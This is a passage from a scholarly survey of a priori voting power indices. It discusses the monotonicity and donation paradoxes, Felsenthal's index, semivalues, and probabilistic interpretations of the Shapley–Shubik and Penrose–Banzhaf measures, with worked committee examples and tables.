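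The Deegan–Packel index fails because it divides by the size of the coalition, and adding a second chamber makes coalitions larger. Among the four property owners, it gives the largest owner 1.67 times as much power as the second largest, but 1.75 times as much if every decision also needs an outsider's consent.

In 1995 Felsenthal and Machover had only the first three columns and compared only indices whose values sum to 1. Of their four indices, only Shapley–Shubik passed in all three columns. They wrote that the two new paradoxes seriously undermined the Banzhaf and Johnston indices "in a hitherto unsuspected way", and regarded the normalised Banzhaf index as "seriously flawed" at best.

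Work in 1998 changed this conclusion in two ways. First, the Shapley–Shubik index, which had passed all the earlier tests, fails the bicameral postulate, so no efficient index in the table passes every test. Second, after Felsenthal and Machover separated I-power from P-power, they withdrew their bloc objection to the normalised Banzhaf index, whose failures concern only shares. Machover later called the 1995 article their worst case of confusing the two notions.

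The table gives a clear result for influence, because the Penrose–Banzhaf measure passes all four tests and the theory behind it explains why. The table is less helpful for shares of a prize. The Shapley–Shubik index has the best record there on the first three tests, but one of them, the bloc postulate, has a rival test that compares a bloc's power with the sum of its members' powers, and the bicameral postulate has no clear justification. Kaniovski and Kurz conclude that immunity to paradoxes cannot settle the choice of index, which is right for indices that sum to 1, the only kind they compare.

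### Does a paradox reveal a fact about power?

Brams and Affuso did not intend their paradox of new members as a reason to reject indices. They wrote that it shows "a limitation in our thinking and models, not an aberration in the phenomenon". People expect power to follow size, but calculation shows that it need not. An index that could never show the paradox would therefore miss a real feature of voting power.

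Holler and Napel extend this argument to the other paradoxes. They write that if avoiding the paradoxes were all that mattered, one could use the voting weights as the measure of power. This measure never rises when a voter gives votes away, and it is always higher for a heavier voter. Nobody accepts it, because many different sets of weights describe the same voting rule. Holler and Napel therefore think an index that can show a departure from the order of the weights is more informative than one that cannot.

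Their comparison with weights is less persuasive than it looks, because turning weights into a power index requires choosing a single set of weights for each rule, and the paradoxes then return. Josep Freixas and Serguei Kaniovski proposed such an index in 2014. It represents each rule by the smallest whole-number weights that produce it, and a voter's power is its share of their total. In an example from Kaniovski and Kurz, the largest voter in [13; 9, 4, 3, 2, 1] gives one vote to the second largest. The smallest weights change from 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 to 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The donor's share rises from 5/12 to 3/7, so even an index built to follow the weights breaks the donation postulate.

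Brams and Affuso's own paradox is well founded. Luxembourg's rise from zero does not depend on the choice of index, and a postulate against it would exclude every index that treats null players correctly. The donation paradox does depend on that choice. In [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1], the donor gains on three of the six measures and loses on the other three, and it does not become critical in any coalition where it was not critical before. The normalised Banzhaf index shows that the small voters lose even more than the donor. This may be useful to know, but it is no reason to think that giving votes away made the donor more powerful.

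A stronger challenge to the postulates comes from models of bargaining. In the model that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989, a randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a budget and the others vote on it. If they reject the proposal, the process repeats. One can treat each member's expected payoff as its P-power. Montero (2014), in *Postulates and paradoxes of voting power in a noncooperative setting*, compares these payoffs with the postulates that Felsenthal and Machover consider essential. Adding a null player can change the other players' payoffs, a voter who matters in some coalitions can expect nothing, and a voter can expect less than another voter whom it dominates. These results follow from how selfish players would behave under the model's rules. Anyone who defines P-power as the expected payoff from bargaining therefore has to argue that the model is wrong before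 using the postulates to reject its results.

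## 1978 to 2018: must more weight mean at least as much power?

Like Montero's bargaining model, the Deegan–Packel and Public Good indices can give a voter less than another voter it dominates, but they produce such reversals from the voting rule alone. Holler ran into the problem in 1978, when he first applied his Public Good Index to the Finnish Parliament, and he recalls in *Pathology or Revelation?* (2011) concluding that it "causes doubt" about the measure. He later saw the reversals as a strength, while Felsenthal and Machover listed them among their three crippling paradoxes.

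### Dominance and weight

In 1958 the mathematician John Isbell introduced the relation of dominance, under the name of desirability. Voter i dominates voter j if, for every coalition S that contains neither of them,

$$v(S\cup\{i\})\ge v(S\cup\{j\})$$

so that i can turn S into a winning coalition whenever j can. The dominance postulate requires g<sub>i</sub>(v) ≥ g<sub>j</sub>(v) whenever i dominates j. Local monotonicity requires the same in a weighted game whenever w<sub>i</sub> ≥ w<sub>j</sub>. An index that breaks it shows the paradox of weighted voting.

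The dominance postulate implies local monotonicity. If player i has at least as much weight as player j, then any coalition that reaches the quota by adding j also reaches it by adding i, so i dominates j.

In weighted games, local monotonicity and the dominance postulate are equivalent. If i dominates j but j doesn't dominate i, then i must be the heavier voter under any weights that produce the rule. If they dominate each other, they can swap weights without changing the rule, so local monotonicity applies in both directions and their values must be equal. It therefore requires equal power for all three members of the committee with 47, 36 and 17 per cent. Outside weighted games, the dominance postulate doesn't constrain some pairs, such as the father and daughter in the family that plans a trip.

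The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices satisfy the postulate because every critical position of a dominated voter can be matched with one of the voter who dominates it. Suppose i dominates j, and j is critical in some coalition. If i is not a member, replacing j with i gives a coalition that still wins and in which i is critical. If i is already a member, i is also critical there, because if the coalition could win without i, it could also win without j. The matched coalitions have the same size, so i does at least as well as j under any index that weights critical positions by coalition size alone. The Johnston index also satisfies the postulate.

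The matching fails if an index counts only minimal winning coalitions. When a stronger voter replaces a weaker one, the coalition still wins, but another member may no longer be needed, in which case the index does not count the new coalition.

### A committee of five

The standard example is [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], with voters A to E. A and B win together with 55 votes. A and C have only 50, so without B, A needs two of the three small voters. Without A, all four others are needed to win. The minimal winning coalitions are therefore AB, ACD, ACE, ADE and BCDE.

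A belongs to four of these, B to two, and C, D and E to three each. The Public Good Index is therefore 4/15 for A, 2/15 for B and 3/15 for each of the others. For the Deegan–Packel index, B receives 1/2 from AB and 1/4 from BCDE, while C receives 1/3 from each of ACD and ACE and 1/4 from BCDE. Dividing these sums by five, the number of coalitions, gives 9/60 for B and 11/60 for C.

| Index (values in per cent) | A (35 votes) | B (20 votes) | C, D, E (15 votes each) |
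| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley–Shubik | 45.0 | 20.0 | 11.7 |
| Johnston | 58.3 | 18.8 | 7.6 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 44.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| Deegan–Packel | 30.0 | 15.0 | 18.3 |
| Public Good | 26.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 |

B is heavier than C under every set of weights that gives this rule, including the simplest one, [5; 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], because A and B can win without anyone else, but A and C cannot.

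B's greater weight also lowers its count of minimal winning coalitions. Replacing C with B in ACD and ACE gives ABD and ABE. Both win, but D and E are now superfluous, so the two coalitions reduce to the same minimal winning coalition, AB.

The economist Mika Widgrén showed how this separates the Public Good Index from the normalised Banzhaf index. The Banzhaf index is a weighted average of the Public Good Index and a second index that counts only critical positions in coalitions with surplus members. The five voters have 25 critical positions, 15 of them in minimal winning coalitions. Of the other ten, A holds seven, B holds three (in ABC, ABD and ABE), and C, D and E hold none. The Public Good Index leaves out these ten positions, which are the ones where B has an advantage over C.

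### The case for an axiom

Felsenthal and Machover argued in 1995 that a voter with at least as many votes as another can contribute at least as much to passing a resolution. They called any a priori measure that breaks local monotonicity "pathological" and thought it unfit to measure power. Michael Allingham had already included the condition among his axioms in 1975. Freixas and Gianfranco Gambarelli made a strict form of it part of their 1997 definition of a reasonable index, requiring that a voter who dominates another without being dominated in return have more power.

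The political philosopher Brian Barry compared indices that can give a member with more weight less power to a broken thermometer. As Braham and Steffen report his argument, we learn nothing new about heat from a thermometer that doesn't rise in a flame. Kaniovski and Kurz call a measure coherent only if it is monotonic, so they don't count the Deegan–Packel and Public Good indices as coherent.

The case for this requirement is strong when power means influence. If every voter tosses a fair coin, the matching of critical positions shows that a voter is at least as likely to be decisive as any voter it dominates. An index of influence that ranks a voter above one that dominates it must therefore rest on some other account of influence.

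The case is weaker when power means a share of a prize, because voters may not want a strong partner. In Holler's example [51; 45, 20, 20, 15], the two voters with 20 votes have joined forces and need one more member. If the voter with 45 joins, either member of the pair becomes superfluous, since 45 and 20 already make a majority. If the voter with 15 joins instead, all three are needed, so the pair has a reason to prefer the smaller partner.

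But this does not make the largest voter weak overall. It can win with any one of the other three, and even the Public Good Index gives it 3/9, against 2/9 for each of the others. So being unwelcome in one coalition is not enough to explain a reversal.

### The reply of Holler and Napel

Holler and Napel (2003), in *Local Monotonicity of Power*, ask whether monotonicity is a property of power itself, in which case every reasonable index must satisfy it, or only of the distribution of power under some rules. They take the second view, and conclude that an index that can never show a voter with more weight having less power is no help to someone who wants to design a rule that prevents this.

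They also object to judging an index by the order of the weights. Theorists study power indices because weight is a poor guide to power, so it seems odd to reject an index for departing from that order. Holler and Napel add that anyone who rejects an index for this reason is claiming that its assumptions about how people decide are invalid, which they think nobody can claim in general.

The objection about weights is weaker than it seems, because Isbell's relation depends only on which coalitions win. The dominance postulate ranks B at least as high as C because B can do everything C can, and the weights 20 and 15 play no part. Someone who distrusts weights can therefore still accept the postulate.

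Their argument about design assumes that the reversals are real. An index that gives B at least as much power as C hides a design fault only if B really has less power, so the argument needs independent evidence that B is worse off than C.

A small change to the rule shows how hard such evidence is to find. Suppose B gives up five of its votes and the quota stays at 51, making the rule [51; 35, 15, 15, 15, 15]. A now needs any two of the others to win, and the other four can still win together. B's Public Good Index rises from 13.3 to 18.2 per cent, even though B can no longer win with A alone and its chance of deciding the outcome falls from 5/16 to 4/16. If the index measured something B cared about, B would have reason to give up the five votes.

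Holler and Napel consider this inference misleading because none of the established indices assumes that voters rationally pursue particular preferences. This answers the charge that the index makes a foolish prediction, but it leaves unclear in what sense B's lower value is a disadvantage to B.

Holler and Napel, following Laruelle and Valenciano, point out another limit of using the postulates to screen indices. Indices of success, which measure how often a voter gets the result it wants whether or not its vote mattered, pass the same monotonicity tests as indices of decisiveness. An index can therefore pass without measuring power. This is a good reason not to treat local monotonicity as sufficient, but it does not show that a reasonable power index may violate it.

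### Reversals with a clear cause

A voter with fewer votes can clearly have more power in some settings, such as when members agree on a coalition in advance. Suppose four members have 40, 20, 20 and 20 votes and the quota is 51. If the three smaller members agree always to vote as the majority of them wishes, their 60 votes decide everything and the member with 40 votes has no influence.

The International Monetary Fund has such groups. When Holler and Napel wrote, its 184 member countries belonged to 24 groups, each with one director on the Executive Board. José María Alonso-Meijide and Carlos Bowles calculated each country's power from its position in the group and the group's position on the board. They used extensions of the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices that the game theorist Guillermo Owen devised for groups formed in advance, and these indices also produced reversals. One reversal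 was between Belgium and India, in a scenario where European Union members formed a single group and decisions needed 85 per cent of the votes.

Restricted communication can have the same effect. In a majority-rule committee whose three members have 45, 40 and 15 votes, any two members can win, so all three have the same power. If the two larger members refuse to negotiate with each other, every winning coalition must include the member with 15 votes, who is then in as strong a position as a blocker.

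Political position can also do this. Suppose the same three members are parties on a line from left to right, with the smallest in the middle, and support for each proposal spreads from one end of the line. The middle party's vote then always completes the majority. The Owen–Shapley spatial index extends this idea to several dimensions by ordering voters by their distance from a proposal. Under this index, a centrally placed voter can have more power than a somewhat heavier voter on the edge.

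These cases show that votes are only one source of power, but not that a voter can have less power than another who is weaker in every relevant respect. In the first example, the effective rule is a majority vote among the three smaller members, which makes the member with 40 votes a null player. An index that respects dominance gives that member no power when applied to the effective rule.

Braham and Steffen similarly think that local monotonicity in votes lacks a convincing justification, because calculating power always requires assumptions about how people behave, and these assumptions affect power too. But they reject the view that reversals are simply a fact of social life. Once one counts everything that gives a voter power, including agreements and the tendency of some voters to vote alike, they expect voters who have more of it to have more power.

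The Public Good Index's reversal in [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] occurs only because the index leaves out coalitions with surplus members. Nobody in that committee has formed a group, refused to negotiate or taken a political position.

### How much Banzhaf restores the order

Widgrén's formula suggests a way to measure how far the Public Good Index is from local monotonicity. Freixas and Kurz (2014), in *The cost of getting local monotonicity*, mixed the two raw counts, |C<sub>i</sub>| for critical positions and |M<sub>i</sub>| for minimal winning coalitions, giving the first a weight α between 0 and 1:

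$$g_i=\alpha\,|C_i|+(1-\alpha)\,|M_i|$$

They then looked for the smallest α at which no weighted game with a given number of voters shows a reversal.

Player i is critical in every minimal winning coalition that contains i, so the mixture counts each of those coalitions once. It counts each coalition that has surplus members, but in which i is still critical, α times. Freixas and Kurz were in effect calculating how much such a coalition must count, compared with a minimal one, for more weight always to mean at least as much power.

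In the committee of five, B belongs to two minimal winning coalitions and is critical in three winning coalitions that are not minimal, so its score is 2 + 3α. C belongs to three minimal winning coalitions and is critical in no others, so its score is 3. The reversal disappears once α reaches 1/3.

Other rules need more. In [2; 2, 1, ..., 1], with n voters, the first voter can pass any proposal alone, and any two of the others can pass one together. The first voter belongs to one minimal winning coalition and is critical in n coalitions altogether. Each of the others belongs to n − 2 minimal winning coalitions and is critical in no others. The first voter's score is therefore at least as high as theirs only if

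$$\alpha n+(1-\alpha)\ge n-2,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \alpha\ge\frac{n-3}{n-1}$$

The Public Good Index can give a voter with more weight less power. Suppose one of ten voters can pass a motion alone, and any two of the other nine can pass it together. The index gives the first voter 1.4 per cent of the power and each of the others 11 per cent. Combining the index's raw counts with those of the Banzhaf index corrects this only if the Banzhaf counts get a weight, α, of at least 7/9.

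Freixas and Kurz used a computer to search for a worse game, because there are too many weighted games to list (993,061,482 with nine voters alone). They described an unknown game by one yes-or-no variable per coalition, with linear constraints that make it a weighted game. For a given α, the computer searched for the game with the largest reversal between two neighbouring voters in the order of strength. They then raised α just enough to remove that reversal and searched again, until the computer found no reversal.

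Among games with up to ten voters, none was worse than [2; 2, 1, ..., 1], and Freixas and Kurz conjecture that this holds for any number of voters. They repeated the search for two narrower classes. The first contains only rules under which two opposing groups can never both win. The second also requires that one of the two sides always wins, so deadlock is impossible.

| Voters | All weighted games | No two opposing groups can both win | Exactly one side always wins |
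| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 6 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 7 | 2/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 5/7 | 2/3 | 3/7 |
| 9 | 3/4 | 5/7 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 7/9 | 3/4 | 5/9 |

The required α approaches 1 in all three columns as the number of voters grows. The Banzhaf count itself is therefore the only fixed mixture that never shows a reversal in a committee of any size. A similar mixture of the Johnston and Deegan–Packel counts has a lower requirement, 1/8 with five voters and 2/5 with eight, but it also approaches 1.

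These fractions understate the Banzhaf contribution, because there are usually more critical positions than memberships in minimal winning coalitions. In the committee of five, mixing the raw counts with α = 1/3 is equivalent to mixing the normalised indices with α = 5/11.

Freixas and Kurz recommend the mixtures that pass as rules for dividing a public good, because they are more equal than the Banzhaf index. When α is 1/2, the smallest value that works for every weighted game with five voters, the committee's shares are 37.5 per cent for A, 17.5 for B and 15 each for C, D and E. These shares are in the right order, but they are hard to reconcile with Holler's reason for his index. He ignores coalitions with surplus members because he attributes them to luck. If he is right, they should count for nothing. If he is wrong, it is hard to see why they should count for half in a committee of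 five and 7/9 in a committee of ten.

The same work also finds that neither the Public Good nor the Deegan–Packel index can produce a reversal under voting rules whose minimal winning coalitions all have the same size. Replacing a voter in one of these coalitions with a stronger voter gives another winning coalition of that size, which must be minimal because no smaller coalition wins. Such rules become rare as committees grow. Freixas and Kurz count 20,079 of them among weighted games with nine voters, about one in 50,000, though a few other games are also free of reversals.

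### Felsenthal's index of the smallest coalitions

An index can also give heavier voters at least as much power as lighter ones without counting any surplus coalitions. Felsenthal (2016), in *A Well-Behaved Index of a Priori P-Power for Simple N-Person Games*, observes that every earlier index of P-power, as far as he knows, violates at least one postulate that people consider compelling. His own index satisfies all of these postulates, including local monotonicity, the donation postulate and conditions on blockers.

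The index counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members. If there are p of these, each with k members, and p<sub>i</sub> of them contain voter i, then

$$F_i=\frac{p_i}{p\,k}$$

Felsenthal's index applies the Deegan–Packel model, in which coalitions are equally likely to form and their members share equally, to a narrower set of coalitions. Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025), in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, explain his reasoning with a game whose minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4}. Voter 2 would never join the second, because it would get a third there and a half in the first. Felsenthal also thinks smaller groups agree more easily.

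The index satisfies the dominance postulate because when a stronger member replaces a weaker one in a smallest winning coalition, the coalition still wins and has the same size. Whether an index can rank a stronger member below a weaker one therefore depends on whether the coalitions it counts still count after such a replacement. Winning coalitions still win, and those of the smallest size remain so, but a minimal winning coalition may stop being minimal.

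In [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] the smallest winning coalition is AB, so Felsenthal's index gives A and B one half each and C, D and E nothing. No voter gets less than a voter with a smaller weight. But C gets the same value as a null player, although BCDE cannot win without it. A and B also get equal power, although A can win without B by adding any two others, while B needs all three others to win without A. The strict condition that Freixas and Gambarelli proposed in 1997 would therefore exclude Felsenthal's index too.

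The index is also very sensitive to small changes in the quota. If the quota rises from 51 to 56, A and B together no longer have enough votes to win. The smallest winning coalitions are now A with any two of the others, so B's value falls from 1/2 to 1/6 and C's rises from 0 to 1/6. B's Shapley–Shubik index falls only from 20 to 15 per cent.

The assumption behind these results is questionable even for the division of a prize. With a quota of 51, if A and B are about to take everything, C and D could offer to join A for a fifth of the prize each, which would leave A with three fifths instead of a half. Equal division rules out such an offer, and without equal division the smallest coalition is no longer the obvious one to form. Felsenthal's index satisfies the postulates he lists, but it gives an implausible result in a very ordinary committee.

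### What a reversal might detect

In his 2011 paper, Holler treats the Public Good Index as an indicator that can be useful even where people doubt it as a measure. He thinks a reversal may be a sign that a rule allows deadlock, or that two opposing groups can both win. The committee of five does allow deadlock, because A and C can tie 50 to 50 with B, D and E.

He illustrates this with a responsibility example from Braham and van Hees. Five people live by a lake, which becomes polluted if the first person pollutes it or if at least three of the other four do. With pollution as the outcome, the minimal winning coalitions are the first person alone and any three of the others. The Public Good Index gives the first person 1/13 of the responsibility and each of the others 3/13, which is absurd because the first person can pollute the lake alone, while the others can do so only if at least three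 of them act.

A clean lake requires the first person and at least two of the others to refrain. For this outcome, the index gives the first person 6/18 and each of the others 3/18. The normalised Banzhaf index gives the first person 11/23 and each of the others 3/23, whether the outcome is a clean lake or a polluted one. Holler suggests that the reversal may mean someone has asked the wrong question, and the polluting version is indeed the one in which two separate groups can each bring about the outcome.

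However, the Public Good Index is an unreliable sign of problems in a voting rule. Under [3; 2, 1, 1], A alone has two votes and loses, and so do B and C together. The rule therefore allows deadlock, but the index gives no voter less power than a voter with less weight.

A reversal can also occur when nothing is wrong with the voting rule. Holler conjectured that no reversal occurs with fewer than six voters if exactly one side always wins, and wondered whether this might hold for larger bodies too. Freixas and Kurz's figures confirm the conjecture for up to five voters and refute the extension to six. Their example with six voters is [7; 4, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1]. The votes total thirteen, so exactly one side always reaches the quota of seven. The voter with four votes belongs to three minimal winning coalitions, but each voter with three votes belongs to four.

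Kurz nevertheless wants to keep the Public Good Index on the list of reasonable indices. One of his reasons is that an index can count a voter's winning coalitions, its critical positions or its minimal winning coalitions, and dropping the third kind of index would leave a gap.

His other reason is that certain indices built from weights satisfy symmetry, efficiency, the null player property and local monotonicity. Anyone who thinks these four properties are all a reasonable index needs must either accept those indices as reasonable or concede that the list is missing something essential. He also sees little reason to require monotonicity only for weighted games, since one can make the same comparisons wherever one voter dominates another.

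Kurz partly accepts Holler's view that the reversals are a feature, in that they may identify special games. But he has seen no convincing explanation of what they indicate, and asks for more work. Reversals arise because a voter who needs fewer allies can end up in fewer minimal winning coalitions, but nobody has yet explained why needing fewer allies should count as having less power.

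## 1977 to 2008: deriving indices from how people vote

The argument over the Public Good Index has lasted partly because nobody has explained what a low value means for the voter who gets it. An alternative is to first decide what an index should measure, such as a voter's chance of changing the outcome, and then compute it from the voting rule and an assumption about how people vote. The index's properties follow from that definition, so the dispute is about the assumption instead of lists of criteria.

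### Straffin's two assumptions

In 1977 the mathematician Philip Straffin showed that the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index both give a voter's chance of deciding the outcome, under different assumptions about voters. Suppose voter j says yes to a proposal with probability x<sub>j</sub>, and let f<sub>i</sub> be voter i's chance of deciding the outcome. In [3; 2, 1, 1], A decides it unless B and C both vote no, and B decides it when A votes yes and C votes no:

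$$f_A = x_B + x_C - x_B x_C,\qquad f_B = x_A(1-x_C)$$

These chances change with the proposal, because some proposals are more popular than others. A measure of the voting rule itself has to average over proposals. Leech (1989), in *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*, states the two assumptions Straffin used for this:

- Independence: each voter's probability of voting yes is a separate random number, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
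- Homogeneity: all voters have the same probability t of voting yes, and t is a random number for which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Under independence, each x averages 1/2 and the product of two of them averages 1/4, so A's chance is 3/4 and B's is 1/4, the Penrose–Banzhaf values. Under homogeneity, the formulas become 2t − t² and t − t². Since t averages 1/2 and t² averages 1/3, A's chance is 2/3 and B's is 1/6, the Shapley–Shubik values.

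The results differ because a shared leaning makes voters agree more often. Two voters with a common t vote alike two thirds of the time, compared with half the time for independent voters. B matters only if A and C disagree, so B's chance falls from 1/4 to 1/6. A matters unless B and C both vote no, which happens in a third of cases under homogeneity and a quarter under independence.

Leech shows that Straffin's independence assumption is stronger than necessary. Each voter's probability enters the formula without squares or higher powers, so only its average matters. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure therefore requires only that voters act independently and that each, averaged over proposals, is as likely to vote yes as no, even if some hold firm views on everything while others waver. The Shapley–Shubik formula contains t², and higher powers of t in larger committees, so Leech concludes that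 t must be uniformly distributed. That is true if the index has to work for committees of every size. For three voters, only the averages of t and t² matter, and a t that is either 0.21 or 0.79 with equal probability gives almost exactly the same result.

Leech recommends the Shapley–Shubik index where voters share a set of values and the Banzhaf index where they act independently. Many real bodies fit neither description, because members of one party think alike and members of different parties don't. One can represent this by mixing the two assumptions. Suppose A and C in [3; 2, 1, 1] share a leaning and B acts independently. B's chance of being decisive is then 1/6, because A and C disagree less often than independent voters do, while C's is 1/4. B and C have identical roles under the rule but different power, so the result no longer measures the rule alone. An a priori index needs an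 assumption that treats all voters alike, as both of Straffin's do.

### The indices that remain without efficiency

Axioms lead to almost the same indices. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, kept all of Shapley's axioms except efficiency. They considered efficiency natural for a fair division, but wanted to describe the prospects of someone who plays a given role in a game. They called the resulting indices semivalues. For simple games, Carreras, Freixas and Puente (2003), in *Semivalues as power indices*, derive semivalues from symmetry, the transfer and dummy axioms, and the condition that no value is negative.

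A semivalue adds up the coalitions in which a voter is critical and gives each a weight that depends only on the coalition's size:

$$g_i(v)=\sum_{S\in C_i}p_{|S|},\qquad p_s\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{s=1}^{n}\binom{n-1}{s-1}p_s=1$$

Dubey and colleagues proved this formula for all cooperative games, and Einy (1987), in *Semivalues of Simple Games*, proved it for simple games. The last condition comes from the dummy axiom, which requires that a dictator get 1. A dictator is critical in every coalition it belongs to, and the binomial coefficient counts those coalitions by size. There are n weights and one equation, so n − 1 weights remain to be chosen.

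With three voters the equation is p<sub>1</sub> + 2p<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>3</sub> = 1. In [3; 2, 1, 1], A is critical in AB, AC and ABC and gets 2p<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>3</sub>, while B and C get p<sub>2</sub> each. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure sets all three weights to 1/4.

Adding efficiency fixes the remaining weights. In a committee of three that decides unanimously, each member gets p<sub>3</sub>, so p<sub>3</sub> must be 1/3. In [3; 2, 1, 1] the values sum to 4p<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>3</sub>, which must equal 1, so p<sub>2</sub> is 1/6, and the equation then makes p<sub>1</sub> 1/3. These are the Shapley–Shubik weights. For any number of voters, the only efficient semivalue is the Shapley–Shubik index. Carreras, Freixas and Puente don't consider inefficiency a flaw in the other semivalues, because they find that the proportions between the values express power well enough.

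In [3; 2, 1, 1], symmetry, positivity, the null player property and efficiency together allow A any share of the power, from none to all. A semivalue need not satisfy efficiency, but it gives A at least twice as much power as B, so A's share is at least one half unless all three players get zero.

Some semivalues violate positivity by giving everyone zero in certain games. In a committee where any k of the n members can pass a proposal, a member is critical only in coalitions of exactly k members. If the weight on those coalitions, p<sub>k</sub>, is zero, the semivalue gives every member zero. Positivity therefore requires every weight to be greater than zero. Semivalues that meet this condition are called regular.

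### Every semivalue as a shared leaning

Dubey and colleagues also asked which semivalues can be defined for committees of all sizes so that adding a null player changes nobody else's power. This condition rules out some weights that are valid for a single committee size. With three voters, for example, one could set p<sub>2</sub> to 1/2 and the other weights to zero. If a null player joins, each coalition has a version with the newcomer and one without, so each old weight must equal the sum of the new weights for that size and the next size up. Since p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>3</sub> are zero, the new weights for sizes two and three must also be zero, so they cannot add up to p<sub>2</sub>, which is 1/2.

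The semivalues that pass this test are exactly those with weights of the form

$$p_s=\mathrm{E}\!\left[t^{\,s-1}(1-t)^{\,n-s}\right]$$

where t is a random number between 0 and 1 and E stands for its average effect over proposals. The expression in brackets is the probability that a particular s − 1 of the other voters say yes and the rest say no, if everyone says yes with probability t. So every such semivalue is a voter's chance of deciding the outcome when all voters share a leaning, as in Straffin's homogeneity assumption, but with any distribution of t. The uniform distribution produces the Shapley–Shubik index, and a t that is always 1/2 produces the Penrose–Banzhaf measure.

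| How t varies between proposals | A in [3; 2, 1, 1] | B and C, each | A's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 1/2 (Penrose–Banzhaf) | 0.750 | 0.250 | 60% |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 (Shapley–Shubik) | 0.667 | 0.167 | 67% |
| Always 0.9 | 0.990 | 0.090 | 85% |
| Always 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.090 | 51% |
| Product of two uniform random numbers | 0.389 | 0.139 | 58% |

In a body that approves almost everything, A's veto matters a great deal, while B matters only in the rare cases when C votes no. In a body that rejects almost everything, A usually has no ally, so its veto rarely makes a difference.

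The last row reproduces the arbitrary index that gives each member of a unanimous committee of k a power of 1/k<sup>2</sup>. This index results if voters share the leaning t in that row, which averages 1/4, so it correctly describes a body that tends to reject proposals. For this family of indices, an assumption about behaviour is therefore as easy to find as an axiom. There must also be a reason to believe the assumption, and the voting rule gives no reason to prefer a t that averages 1/4.

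### A voting rule and a pattern of votes

Laruelle and Valenciano made voters' behaviour an explicit input alongside the voting rule. Their model gives every coalition S a probability p(S) that exactly its members vote yes. These probabilities can represent any behaviour, including the effects of parties, feuds and habits. They treat a voting rule as a set of seats that exist before anyone sits in them. In *Voting power: notes for a revision of the paradigm* they describe the Shapley–Shubik index as the result of applying a value for players to a game without players.

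They define two quantities. Success is the probability that the decision goes the way the voter voted:

$$\text{success}_i=\sum_{i\in S,\;v(S)=1}p(S)\;+\sum_{i\notin S,\;v(S)=0}p(S)$$

Decisiveness is the probability that the voter is successful and that the decision would have been different if the voter had voted the other way. For every coalition S in which i is critical, this happens both when exactly S votes yes and when exactly S without i does:

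$$\text{decisiveness}_i=\sum_{S\in C_i}\bigl[\,p(S)+p(S\setminus\{i\})\,\bigr]$$

If all 2<sup>n</sup> patterns of votes are equally likely, decisiveness is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and success is Rae's index. Decisiveness is the Shapley–Shubik index if every number of yes votes from 0 to n is equally likely and all groups of the same size are equally likely to be the yes voters. With three voters, the patterns with no yes votes and with three yes votes then have probability 1/4 each, and the other six patterns have probability 1/12 each. In [3; 2, 1, 1], the probability that A votes yes and is decisive is 5/12, and the probability that A votes no and is decisive is 3/12, so A's index is 2/3. More generally, decisiveness is a semivalue whenever the probability of a pattern depends only on the number of yes votes.

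Laruelle and Valenciano note that the Johnston, Deegan–Packel and Public Good indices do not arise in this way. If voting behaviour does not change with the rule, decisiveness is a sum of contributions with fixed weights, so it satisfies the transfer axiom. These three indices and the normalised Banzhaf index violate that axiom.

### What counts as deciding a vote

The choice between the two main indices depends on what it means to decide a vote, as well as on whether voters act independently. In *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, Kurz and Napel (2018) consider a roll call in which voters answer yes or no in random order. A voter is pivotal if the result is open before their answer and certain after it.

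In the game [3; 2, 1, 1], suppose voters A, B and C answer in random order, each voting yes or no by a fair coin toss. If A answers first, only a no settles the outcome, so A is pivotal with probability 1/2. If A answers second, it is always pivotal after a yes and pivotal half the time after a no, for a probability of 3/4. If A answers last, it is pivotal unless B and C both voted no, which again gives 3/4. The average is 2/3, A's Shapley–Shubik value. With the same coin tosses, the probability that A is critical once everyone has voted is 3/4, its Penrose–Banzhaf value.

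Kurz and Napel prove that the Shapley–Shubik index equals the probability of being pivotal, for every voting rule, if and only if the probability of a pattern of votes depends only on the number of yes votes. Straffin's homogeneity assumption meets this condition, and so do independent coin tosses. Shapley and Shubik's random-order account assumed that everybody votes yes, which critics had attacked since the 1950s. The theorem makes that assumption unnecessary.

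Exactly one voter is pivotal in each roll call, so the voters' probabilities of being pivotal add up to 1. This explains efficiency without a prize. The weak point is that the explanation depends on the order of voting. In a show of hands, nobody votes first, so one cannot say whose vote settled the matter without making up a sequence, though one can still say whose change of mind would have altered the result.

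### The postulates under any behaviour

Laruelle and Valenciano then checked how success and decisiveness fare with the postulates that theorists had drawn from the paradoxes.

| Postulate | Decisiveness | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donation | Always holds | Always holds |
| Bloc | Always holds | Always holds |
| Dominance | Holds if a pattern's probability depends only on the number of yes votes | Same condition |
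| A blocker has at least as much power as anyone else | Same condition as for dominance | Holds if all voters are equally likely to vote yes |
| Bicameral | Holds if the chambers vote independently | Holds if, in addition, members of the same chamber are equally likely to vote yes |

The donation postulate holds however people vote, because donating weight never makes the donor critical in a coalition where it was not critical before. This is true of every coalition, so the coalitions' probabilities don't matter.

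Dominance is different. In Laruelle and Valenciano's four-seat example, seat 4 can pass a proposal with any one of the others, and seats 1, 2 and 3 can pass one together. This is the weighted game [3; 1, 1, 1, 2], with seat 4 the strongest. Suppose that only two patterns of votes occur, each half the time: seats 1, 2 and 3 vote yes and seat 4 votes no, or the reverse. When the three vote yes, the proposal passes and each of them is critical. When only seat 4 votes yes, the proposal fails, and any of the three could have saved it. Seats 1, 2 and 3 are therefore decisive every time and always get the result they voted for, so their decisiveness and success are both 1, while seat 4's are both 0.

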